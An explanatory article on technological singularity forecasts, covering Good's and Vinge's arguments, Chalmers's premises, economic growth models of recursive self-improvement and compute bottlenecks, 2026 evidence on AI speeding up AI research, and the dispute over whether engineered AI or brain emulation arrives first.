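# Singularity forecasts and the dispute over whether engineered AI or brain emulation comes first

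## What a singularity forecast claims, and the routes it considers

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period of very fast change that would begin once machines do the work of improving machines. Forecasters call the rise in machine intelligence that would drive it an intelligence explosion. They usually start from human-level AI, which could do nearly all intellectual work about as well as a capable person, and expect it to lead to superhuman AI, which would outperform the best humans at nearly all of that work. They agree on little else. Some expect people to engineer the first such system, some think a search that imitates evolution could find one, and others expect it to be a software copy of a human brain.

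### The original argument and two early dates

Most of the discussion goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

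The argument is persuasive mainly because of how it defines the machine. A machine that surpasses people at every intellectual task also surpasses them at designing machines, because that is an intellectual task. Much of the later dispute is about how large each improvement would be and how long each round would take, which don't follow from the definition.

Good also had to explain why anyone would build such a machine. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, because it is easier to make human brains the usual way. Good answered that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost. He gave no calculation to support this. In effect, he was guessing that machine ability would not naturally stop at the human level, and singularity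 forecasts still depend on some version of that guess.

Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the idea back before 1965, to Alan Turing, who in 1951 thought that machines would soon outstrip people once they had begun to think, and to a 1959 paper by Good. In 1965 Good added a date, judging it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

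Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularised the word "singularity" for this event. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave no probability, and as of late 2026 about four years of that window remain. He chose calendar years because a critic had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent the previous thirty years promising results within thirty years. In the abstract, he used the looser "within thirty years", a period that ended in 2023.

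Vinge based his date largely on progress in computer hardware, which he thought amazingly steady. At a 1992 workshop on thinking machines, most participants estimated that computers would match the brain's raw processing power in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believe. If they were right, the computers of the day might have been ten orders of magnitude short of the brain's power, and Vinge conceded that there might then never be a singularity, only some very powerful hardware that nobody could improve further.

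He listed four ways in which superhuman intelligence might come about:

- computers that "wake up" as superhumanly intelligent beings
- large networks that do so together with their users
- interfaces so intimate that the people using them count as superhuman
- biological improvement of the human intellect

Vinge's list of routes does not include brain emulation. He suspected that amplifying human intelligence would be much easier than building a mind from scratch, so his forecast does not depend on AI alone.

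### Date, speed and route

A singularity forecast usually makes three claims: when superhuman AI will arrive, how fast AI will go from human-level to far superhuman (the takeoff), and by what route the first system will arrive. These claims often appear in one sentence, and readers can easily treat evidence for one as evidence for the others.

The philosopher David Chalmers laid out the argument in a form that makes the joints visible. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives three premises:

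1. There will be AI of at least human level before long.
2. If there is, AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human will follow soon after.
3. If that exists, AI far beyond any human will follow soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise makes an exception for what Chalmers calls defeaters, such as a disaster, a loss of interest or a deliberate effort to prevent the outcome. He measures intelligence only by behaviour, so the argument does not depend on whether a machine is conscious.

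The first premise is about dates and the other two are about speed, so a critic can reject either kind of claim and accept the other. Chalmers defended the argument for an explosion while saying that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, though he thought it more likely than not by 2100. The twentieth century ended without the machine Good had forecast, but that does not refute his argument about what would happen if somebody built one.

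One could also hold the reverse, that human-level AI will arrive in a few years and then improve slowly because each advance is harder than the last. Someone with that view would reject the singularity hypothesis as Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, states it. In his version, the intelligence of artificial agents grows at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the people who made them. Superhuman AI could exist without that acceleration or so large a gap.

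None of the three premises names a route, but in practice the route affects the other two claims. Some dates depend on it. Chalmers notes that Ray Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2030 relied on an estimate of when people could emulate a whole brain, whereas Eliezer Yudkowsky's early forecast of a singularity by 2021 extrapolated hardware trends. Someone who thinks emulation is the wrong route has no reason to accept a date based on it.

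Speed depends on the route as well. Chalmers calls a method of making AI "extendible" if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. A learning algorithm probably qualifies. It is doubtful that emulation does, because past a certain point a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent. To go further, somebody would have to run the copy on faster hardware, alter it, or learn enough from it to build something else.

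### Four routes

**Engineered AI** is AI that people design and train without copying any particular brain. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, calls it *de novo* AI, or AI built from the ground up. Today's neural networks, such as the language model behind a chatbot, count as engineered although nobody writes their behaviour by hand. Engineers choose the network's layout, the data and a measure of error. A training algorithm then adjusts a very large number of connection strengths in small steps to reduce the error. Chalmers lists machine learning separately from "direct programming", where people write out the whole program, and doubts that direct programming will succeed. Both are engineered AI because people design the process that produces the system.

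**Evolved systems** come from repeated variation and selection, usually through a genetic algorithm. To evolve a controller for a simulated walking robot, a programmer starts with a thousand random controllers, scores each by how far the robot gets, discards the worst, makes altered copies of the rest, and repeats this for many generations. Ordinary neural network training calculates which way to change each connection, whereas a genetic algorithm tries random changes and keeps what works. The line between evolved systems and engineered AI is not sharp, since people still write the scoring rule, and Eth treats genetic algorithms as one more tool for designing engineered AI.

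**Neuromorphic AI** borrows some working principles of the brain without copying any one brain. An example would have been the machine Good expected, a very large artificial neural net with many units working in parallel and a design partly suggested by a theory of how groups of brain cells fire together. Its artificial synapses would have a small chance of strengthening by one step after successful use and a small chance of weakening after disuse, and its instructors would teach it by reward and punishment, much as one teaches a child. Some of this resembles modern AI, whose networks took their name and early inspiration from neurons, but findings about real brains shape much more of the design in neuromorphic AI.

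**Brain emulation** means scanning a particular brain in detail and building a software model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original, as Sandberg (2013) describes it in *Feasibility of whole brain emulation*. Many authors call a human emulation an upload, or an em. Models of the adult fruit fly's brain come closest to a working example. They are built on a complete connectome, a map of the brain's neurons and the synapses between them. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reports that these models span the whole brain and have successfully predicted neural responses in the circuits for feeding and grooming.

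Good also considered simulating every neuron of a person. He estimated that this might cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars per artificial neuron, and he doubted that anyone would spend more than about a hundred million pounds.

*Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, summarises his five routes to superintelligence: artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation, improved biological brains, brain-computer interfaces, and networks and organisations. Enhanced brains may matter early on, but Chalmers expects that anything with a biological core will be limited in speed and architecture, and that non-biological systems will overtake it.

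How seriously people take emulation seems to depend a good deal on whom you ask. Bostrom and Vincent Müller asked several groups which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, allowing more than one choice. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, the groups answered very similarly except on whole brain emulation, which was chosen by 0% of respondents from the hundred most-cited authors in AI and 46% of those from conferences on artificial general intelligence.

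### Simulation and emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues, following a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, distinguish "simulation" from "emulation", though people often use the words interchangeably. A simulation matches the outputs of the original system when given the same inputs and starting conditions, but its internal processes may be quite different. An emulation matches the outputs because it carries out the same internal causal processes, down to some chosen level of biological detail.

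A language model trained on somebody's diary can convincingly imitate the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make up something plausible. An emulation of the writer's brain would recall the memory or report that there was none. Better training on the same diary would not recover such memories, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. So a chatbot that imitates a particular person, however well, is engineered AI and not evidence that emulation has arrived.

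A model can count as a brain emulation without being a good one. Zanichelli and colleagues use the term "minimal brain emulation" for a model with the minimum properties needed to count as an emulation. The properties they consider include the accuracy of the wiring, the share of the brain's neurons in the model, the variety of cell types and whether connections can change. They treat how closely the model's predictions match the living brain as a separate question of measurement.

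### Why the order matters, and who holds what

Forecasters care which route comes first because the routes differ in cost, takeoff speed, how much warning people would get, and the values of the first systems. Eth expects an emulation to keep the human values of the person scanned and to improve slowly because brains are messy, whereas the first engineered system might be far more capable than any human from the start, with values its makers had struggled to specify. Vinge, by contrast, thought a mind built from scratch might be more benign than one descended from competing animals.

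The best-known disagreement over which route will come first is between the economist Robin Hanson, who expects brain emulation, and Yudkowsky, who expects engineered AI that improves itself. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their exchange. Earlier sceptics, including the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the physicist Roger Penrose, argued that no computer could emulate human thought. Several people appear more than once below because their view on one claim does not determine their views on the others.

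| Position | Claim at issue | Main holders |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI would soon lead to an intelligence explosion | Speed | Good, Vinge, Yudkowsky; Chalmers, absent defeaters |
| Engineered AI arrives first, and soon | Route and date | Yudkowsky on the route; Vinge on the date |
| An evolution-like search could produce human-level AI | Route | Chalmers, as one of several open possibilities |
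| Brain emulation arrives first | Route | Hanson |
| Human-level AI is decades away or impossible | Date | Chalmers in 2010 (decades away); Dreyfus and Penrose (impossible for a computer) |

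## The case for a rapid intelligence explosion

Good's argument gives a reason to expect a first machine-made improvement, but an explosion requires a long series of improvements, none much smaller or slower to arrive than the one before. Later defenders of the idea have mostly tried to explain why the series would continue.

### Why one improvement might lead to the next

Chalmers treats the series of increasingly intelligent AIs as a mathematical induction. Suppose the first AI to exceed every human is 10% more intelligent than its makers, and that any designer 10% more intelligent than its makers can design a system 10% more intelligent than the best they could design. Then the first AI can build a second that is 10% more intelligent than itself, the second can build a third, and so on. Forty-nine such steps multiply intelligence more than a hundredfold.

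The second supposition is the doubtful one. Chalmers calls it the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. For his argument to work, the thesis has to hold for only one kind of system that people can build, over perhaps a hundred generations. But if a 10% gain in intelligence leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting level.

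His evidence for the thesis is thin. He points out that Alan Turing's fairly small advantage in design ability over an average person was enough for him to design a computer, where the average person would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is a single data point from the early history of computing, when easy discoveries still remained. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing intelligent systems. Both replies seem right. The example shows at most that the thesis can hold at one moment, but an explosion needs it to hold over many generations.

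The argument does not need a measure of general intelligence. Chalmers shows that it works for any ability, such as programming, as long as having more of it makes a system better at building systems with that ability. An explosion in programming ability would also increase whatever abilities are correlated with it, which might include scientific ability but might not include wisdom. In principle, a system well below human level overall could start the explosion if it were good at improving systems like itself, though Chalmers thought humans were the clearest example of anything with that capacity.

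Faster computers could shorten an intelligence explosion. If computing speed doubles every two years of research, and the researchers run on those computers, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next six months, and infinitely many fit into four years. Ray Solomonoff, an AI researcher, made this argument in 1985, and Yudkowsky repeated it in 1996. Physical law would stop the doubling at some finite speed, but Chalmers thinks human thought is unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limits. He also notes that a large gain in speed would have some of the effects of an explosion even if the gains in intelligence shrank. He thought the most likely obstacle was motivation, because people or the AIs themselves might decide not to build the next system.

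### How much thinking does thinking buy?

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked how much more thinking an AI could do if it used its thinking to improve itself, by getting more computers, faster computers or better algorithms. He called this gain the return on cognitive reinvestment.

To show why the number matters, he described the first human-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron in the reactor led on average to *k* new ones. A reaction dies away if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. In Fermi's reactor, *k* reached 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. The growth was this slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the breakdown of fission products. If *k* had been 1.0006 without the late neutrons, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.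 So two reactions with the same return, *k*, can differ in speed by a factor of more than a thousand, depending on how long each round takes.

Yudkowsky said he did not mean this as an argument by analogy, since uranium doesn't think. He used it to sort the possible positions into three cases:

- **Fizzle** (*k* below 1). Each further gain in performance takes exponentially more computing power, the easy discoveries run out, and self-improvement soon stalls. Engineers could build a John von Neumann, but a million of them would achieve only a little more than one.
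- **Combustion** (*k* slightly above 1). AI joins the world economy gradually and raises its growth rate, and no single system matters much. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson.
- **Explosion** (*k* well above 1, with short rounds). An AI rewrites its own software or gets hold of far more of the servers that already exist, so it need not wait for anyone to build a chip factory.

His argument for the last case starts with human evolution. Evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains did not become drastically harder to produce over that range. People then invented farming, science and computers, but could not use them to give themselves bigger brains or faster neurons. An AI could use its advances to improve its own mind in these ways, so its growth should be steeper than ours.

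Yudkowsky admits that this version of the evolutionary argument is extremely oversimplified. It still counts against the fizzle, because it suggests that returns had not collapsed by the time evolution reached the human brain. It cannot show whether returns would hold up for another ten or twenty doublings. Yudkowsky treats the size of the return as an open problem and doubts that anyone could work out when an explosion would occur.

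### Seven things that might slow it down

After a workshop, Anders Sandberg was struck by how confident some people were about the speed of self-improvement, and he posted a list of seven things that might limit it. Loosemore and Goertzel (2011) replied in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, addressing the possible limits one at a time.

Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel define an explosion as a climb from human-level intelligence (1H) to 100H or 1,000H. At 1,000H, if the gain were all in speed, an AI could go from school physics to the theory of relativity in a day. The climb begins when an AI that understands its own design "turns up for work" at an AI laboratory. A robot that could do any household job would not be enough, because the pace would still depend on how fast human researchers think. They treat whether and when anyone can build the first such AI as questions separate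 from the explosion itself.

Loosemore and Goertzel set no deadline, and would count even a climb that took a century as an explosion of sorts. A thousandfold rise over a century is growth of about 7% a year. Thorstad means something much faster. He notes that intelligence doubling every two years would still take twenty years to rise a thousandfold, and that most authors mean a quicker process than that. Because they mean different things by an explosion, both sides could well be right.

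Sandberg's first two limits are economic growth and the availability of investment. Loosemore and Goertzel reply to both by arguing that a working human-level AI would attract money whatever the state of the economy, partly because governments would race each other to it as they did to the Moon. This is probably their safest reply.

On software complexity, they say an AI that found its own code too hard to improve could leave it alone and move to faster hardware. If an AI understood its code as well as a human programmer would, they expect it to improve the code further, because it could connect directly to programming tools.

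Hardware could slow the start of an intelligence explosion. If the first AI capable of starting one needs a world-class supercomputer, the world could build perhaps hundreds more of these machines in a couple of years, but not a million. This would limit copying, which is a large part of the expected gain because once one AI has become an expert, its owners can run a copy on every machine they have. Loosemore and Goertzel expect falling hardware costs to remove this limit with time.

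Bandwidth could bind between AIs or within one. Between them it should matter little, since research divides into many separate problems. Within a single AI it might restrict working memory, if every part of that memory has to connect to every other part. But signals in the brain are slow, and a machine with the brain's general layout could run its signals much faster before bandwidth became a problem. They answer the worry about lightspeed lags in the same way. Replacing the brain's chemical signalling with silicon and copper might give a thousandfold speedup, and it would be an odd coincidence if evolution had settled on a design that the speed of light prevents anyone from running faster. (They add an eighth worry, that intelligence needs quantum computing, and reply that nothing suggests the brain works that way. If it did, the explosion would wait for suitable hardware.)

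Several of these replies rely on faster hardware. But an AI that thinks a thousand times faster would still have to wait for experiments to run, so the case for a rapid explosion depends mostly on how much experiments would slow research down. Loosemore and Goertzel point out that companies complain about good scientists being scarce and expensive, not about nature being too slow. It would be a coincidence if research had reached both limits at once, they argue, so the limit on experiments must lie further off.

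That is good evidence that experiments were not the main constraint in 2011, but it is a weak guide to a laboratory with a thousand times as many scientists, where something other than scientists would be scarce. Estimating how far off that next limit is requires a quantitative model.

### A simple growth model

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a standard model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how little computing power it takes to train a system to a given level of ability. By one measure, matching the early language model GPT-2, efficiency rose about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Let *L* be the amount of research labour. A common version of the model says that *A* grows at the rate

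g = c Lᵃ / Aᵇ

where *c* is a constant. The exponent *a* says how much extra labour helps. It is usually below 1, because two researchers working side by side rarely achieve twice as much as one. The exponent *b* says how much harder further progress becomes as the software improves.

While people do the research, *L* grows only as fast as laboratories can hire. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, doubling the software's efficiency lets those computers run twice as many AI researchers. *L* then rises in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate becomes proportional to Aᵃ⁻ᵇ. Growth accelerates if *a* is larger than *b*. If the two are equal, growth is exponential and each doubling takes as long as the last. If *a* is smaller, growth slows.

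If *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.5, each doubling of *A* raises the growth rate by a factor of 2 to the power 0.1, so each doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before. Because the doubling times shrink geometrically, infinitely many doublings would take only about 15 times as long as the first. If the first took a year, software would become infinitely efficient after about 15 years.

That cannot happen, because there must be some most efficient way to do a given task on a given chip, and the formula has no such ceiling. The formula also allows a doubling to take a second, although training a large model takes months. As an example of this kind of extrapolation, Thorstad cites a famous 1960 model of population growth, which fitted the past well but implied that the number of people would become infinite by 2026. So a model like this may show whether growth is accelerating now, but it can't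 show how far the acceleration will go.

With *a* = 0.4 and *b* = 0.5, each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last, and there is no runaway growth. At first, though, the two cases differ less than this suggests. Suppose efficiency initially triples every year, doubling every 7.6 months. If that pace held, ten doublings (a thousandfold gain) would take 6.3 years. The table shows the formula's results for comparison, with and without a tenfold jump in research effort on the day AI takes over the research.

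| | a = 0.6, b = 0.5 | a = 0.4, b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling, compared with the last | about 7% shorter | about 7% longer |
| Ten doublings, no initial jump | 4.7 years | 8.8 years |
| Ten doublings after a tenfold jump in research effort | 1.2 years | 3.5 years |

A thousandfold gain comes sooner in the decelerating case with a jump than in the accelerating case without one. Growth can be fast without accelerating, and over the first few years the size of the jump can matter more than the sign of *a* minus *b*.

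### Estimates of the returns to research

The ratio of *a* to *b*, usually called the returns to research, is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. The two cases above have returns of 1.2 and 0.8, and the dividing line in this simple model is 1.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, looked at how quickly research effort has improved AI algorithms. They concluded that the feedback from automated research could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even with no additional chips. Their argument concerns systems that can handle all of AI development unaided. Forethought, the research group behind the paper, distinguishes these from current systems, which still struggle with longer and less well-defined tasks.

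Davidson and Houlden then built a simulation in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). It includes the returns to research and the penalty for having many automated researchers work in parallel. It also includes two factors that the bare formula leaves out, the initial speed-up when those researchers start work and the distance to the limits of what software can do. Davidson and Houlden guess that there is about a 60% chance that the explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten. They measure a year of progress at recent rates, counting gains from both software and chips.

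Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the two papers both rely heavily on one set of estimates, which Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024. If those estimates are wrong, both papers are probably wrong in the same direction.

Cunningham and colleagues make a cruder calculation. When progress is steady, the returns to research equal the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. One widely used estimate is that efficiency triples each year. Research staff and computing power at the leading laboratories have also grown roughly threefold a year, so the return is about 1, almost exactly at the threshold. Other estimates of the growth in efficiency range from 2.5-fold a year for the initial training of frontier models to tenfold a year for the whole development process. If effort still grows threefold a year, those figures give returns of about 0.8 and 2.1. The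 evidence doesn't show whether the returns to AI research are above or below the threshold.

### Do ideas get harder to find too quickly?

Thorstad thinks that these estimates would fall over a long run of self-improvement. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the United States, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research yielded more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. The productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and chips kept improving only because the industry added more people and money. He argues that productivity falls because of the problems, not the people working on them, so AI researchers would face the same decline.

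A defender of the explosion can accept all of this, because the growth model already accounts for it through the exponent *b*. Diminishing returns rule out acceleration only if *b* is larger than *a*, and in Thorstad's own semiconductor example *b* seems to be smaller. Under Moore's law, chip capacity doubles every two years, which means about 21 doublings between 1971 and 2014. Research effort rose eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings. Capacity therefore doubled roughly five times for each doubling of effort, a return far above 1, in a field that economists cite as a prime example of ideas getting harder to find.

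Chip research did not explode, because transistors don't do research. Thorstad also objects that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power, and this objection is harder to answer. Over fifty years the number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 to 114 billion, a factor of about 33 million, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power has produced roughly linear gains in performance. If doubling efficiency adds much less than a doubling of useful research, then *L* does not keep up with *A*, and the simple model overestimates the feedback.

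Proponents reply that linear gains in chess rating need not mean linear gains in useful work. Doubling efficiency also allows twice as many copies of the same researcher to run, even if none of them is smarter. The extra copies help until they get in each other's way or all need something that copying can't provide.

### Experiments that labour cannot replace

AI researchers test ideas by training models, so their most obvious need is computing power for experiments. A million brilliant researchers with one small computer would spend most of their time waiting to use it. A laboratory short of computing power could have its researchers think harder and choose their experiments better, but there is dispute about how far this would make up for the shortage.

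Economists measure it with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. If it is below 1, the scarce input sets a ceiling, and at zero the two have to come in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what each possibility implies for an explosion on fixed hardware:

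- Above 1, the condition is the familiar one, that *a* exceeds *b*.
- At exactly 1, only labour's share of *a* counts. If labour and computing power have equal weight in research, an *a* of 0.6 shrinks to 0.3, and growth slows down.
- Below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu think this implausible, partly because a constant staff of human researchers could then set off an explosion with no AI help.

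To estimate the elasticity, they collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from various years between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries over that time. If laboratories respond by shifting strongly towards computing power, then computing power and researchers are good substitutes. They estimated the elasticity at 2.58, which would make an explosion possible.

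They then changed one assumption: research might need experiments close in size to the largest current models, rather than just computing power. Those models grew so fast that each near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to salaries, even though computing power became cheaper. Laboratories still spent a growing share of their money on these experiments, as they would if they had no substitute for them. Under this assumption the estimate is about zero, and a shortage of computing power would stop the explosion.

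Neither result deserves much confidence. The data consist of 27 observations, each covering one firm in one year. Whitfill and Wu have better data for the first version, but they note that adding the size of the largest models to the calculation changed the answer, which should not have happened if that version were correct. They also had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that every firm in every year used a third as much computing for research as for training, a ratio taken from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate for OpenAI in the same year, in which experiments took about 90% of its research and development computing and final training runs took 10%. Using the wrong ratio would not affect the results if the true ratio stayed constant, but it could distort both estimates if the true ratio changed.

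Eth and Davidson's general reply to the objection is that better algorithms have historically reduced the computing power needed for experiments and training runs, so a fixed stock of computers would support more and more of them. Whitfill and Wu argue that this doesn't help if an experiment has to be near the frontier to be informative. Its size is then a fraction of the largest training run, and better algorithms don't change how many experiments of that relative size the available computers can run.

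The disagreement is about how small an experiment can be and still show how a large model will behave. If a run at a thousandth of the size is informative, a laboratory can do a thousand times as many with the same compute. Whitfill and Wu hold that factor fixed, but AI researchers who learned to extract more from smaller experiments would raise it, and nobody seems to know by how much.

Some improvements may also help only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which better algorithms help only up to a level set by the computing power available for training. If that power stays at 10 units, raising the quality of the algorithms from 1 to 10 raises ability tenfold, and raising it further does nothing. Historical data suggest that progress has favoured large scale in roughly this pattern. This may not have been inevitable, since laboratories expected ever more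 computing power and so had little reason to look for algorithms that would suit a fixed amount.

People could be the scarce input as well. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a formula for how much research is possible with unlimited computing power when some tasks still need a human. If AI can do 90% of research tasks and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half, research capacity levels off at 100 times what the human researchers could do alone. At 99% of tasks, the ceiling is 10,000 times. If the tasks have to come in fixed proportions, the ceilings are only 10 and 100 times.

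Growth under a ceiling of this kind can be very large but not infinite. Such a ceiling also makes automating the last few tasks matter more than automating the first ninety per cent, so a laboratory could automate most of its research and still get only part of the possible acceleration.

### What the loop looked like in 2026

By 2026 AI systems were doing enough AI research that people began measuring the feedback from AI to its own progress. In September, Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether this feedback had become self-sustaining, meaning that AI would keep speeding up AI progress without further growth in human staff or computing power. This is a weaker condition than an intelligence explosion, which by their definition requires abilities to become infinite in finite time.

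In this model, the loop sustains itself if the product of three numbers exceeds 1. The first is the return to research, assumed to be 1. The second is how much ability rises when software becomes more efficient. Ability is measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and a doubling of efficiency adds about four and a half points. The third is how much extra research effort each point brings.

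With a return of 1, doubling efficiency has to double research effort. Spread over four and a half points, that is roughly 15% more research per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so the condition would hold if switching to the newer model made Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

The best available evidence suggests a lower figure. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. In February 2025, it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. In the April 2026 system card for another model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold over the same period would have required a nearly twelvefold gain.

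Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate. People are poor judges of their own productivity, and a trial in early 2025 found that AI tools made experienced programmers slower. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would be only about 4% a point. Engineers' output is also just one part of research, so even an accurate figure for it would overstate the gain in research overall.

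The conclusion depends on the inputs. If efficiency is growing tenfold a year, the top of the published range, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7%, so a gain of 9% per point would be enough. But that result requires both the fastest estimate of software progress and the highest estimate of AI's help. With most combinations of estimates, the loop was not self-sustaining, and a fair reading of the evidence is that it isn't yet.

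The evidence for a rapid intelligence explosion was getting stronger. Lines of code merged per engineer at Anthropic rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, although it is easy to produce more code than necessary. When Anthropic compared its models with human researchers at choosing the next step in a research project, the models released in 2025 won half the time and Mythos Preview won 64% of the time. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. That figure measures use rather than benefit, but a company doesn't usually devote scarce computing power to something useless.

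The help from AI is very uneven. Recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on well-defined optimisation problems, but they mostly fail at complex debugging. Researchers who tried to have AI carry out whole projects found weaknesses in both how it chose what to work on and how it did the work.

If AI can improve only some parts of AI development, a short burst of progress is more likely than a long one. Suppose that running a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces the compute for that process to nothing, the total only halves. Some parts of the software are also already close to their limits. For example, code that uses 50% of a chip's capacity can improve by at most a factor of two. The feedback could look self-sustaining for a time, then stall on the tasks AI still couldn't do.

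The gains might also stay narrow. Cunningham and colleagues consider a case in which AI becomes very good at the tasks that feed the loop, which tend to be those where a computer can check the answer, and improves much more slowly at everything else. Software and mathematics might advance quickly while medicine and management barely changed. Chalmers had allowed for this possibility when he asked which other abilities would improve along with programming. Such a loop would still speed up AI research, but it would not by itself lead to superhuman AI in the usual sense. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow kind of loop is more likely in the near term, and add that a narrow system might discover a better way of learning and so spread the gains to other tasks.

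All of this assumes a fixed supply of chips, but in practice the supply grows. Better AI earns more revenue and attracts more investment, which pays for more computing power, which makes better AI. This second loop could overcome a shortage of computing power, but only as fast as people can build the infrastructure. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

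Forecasters disagree widely. In August 2025, METR asked experts and experienced forecasters how likely it was that the growth rate of effective computing power, which combines chips and software, would triple by 2029. The experts' median answer was 20% and the forecasters' was 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help. These forecasts concern different events, because an AI could build its successor without help and still take as long as people would have.

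## The case that engineered AI arrives first, and soon

An intelligence explosion could start from any system good enough at improving systems like itself, so the arguments for an explosion don't show what kind of system will start it. Most people who expect superhuman AI soon expect it to be engineered. They think that copying a brain is unnecessary, that engineered AI is useful at every stage of development while a partial emulation earns very little, and that emulation can't work until several technologies are all ready. These arguments are older than today's AI systems, so the last few years are a partial test of them.

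### Aircraft were not scanned birds

In *Against Whole Brain Emulation*, Tim Tyler points out that engineers did not learn to fly by scanning and copying birds. Birds showed that flight was possible and gave people ideas, but not the details of a propeller aircraft, a jet or a helicopter. Tyler sees the same pattern in many other fields. Nobody designed water filters by scanning kidneys or the Hoover Dam by copying a beaver dam, and submarines don't look much like fish. He would find it very strange if machine intelligence were an exception.

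He objects to a narrower claim than the title suggests, namely that people will scan somebody's brain and run it on a computer before anyone finds another way to build an intelligent machine. He doesn't object to looking to the brain for clues.

Supporters of emulation often compare it to running an old program on a new computer. A programmer can write an emulator that imitates the old computer's processor, then run the program without understanding how the program works. Tyler replies that this saves effort only when the program is complicated and the processor is simple. He argues that a brain has no clear division between hardware and software, and that much of its complexity is in the small-scale machinery that an emulator has to reproduce.

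Hanson answers in *Reply to Jones on Ems* that an emulation need not reproduce all the small-scale machinery. Emulating something that processes signals requires finding out which signals matter and how each part turns its inputs into outputs, and these are usually a tiny fraction of the physical activity. As evidence, he cites the 200,000 people who were already using artificial ears. This example shows that the principle works for one component at the edge of the nervous system, where engineers know what the input means. It is much weaker evidence about the parts of the brain that do the thinking, because engineers mostly don't know what the inputs there mean.

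A better reply to the flight analogy itself is that aircraft designers had a principle to work from. About a century before the first powered flights, George Cayley understood that a fixed wing could provide lift while something else provided thrust, and later experimenters could measure the lift on a model wing. Nobody has shown that general intelligence has a principle that simple. If it depends on hundreds of special mechanisms that evolution accumulated, copying the brain might be the only practical way to get them all. Engineers may also have ignored biology in the past only because they lacked instruments that could show how it worked.

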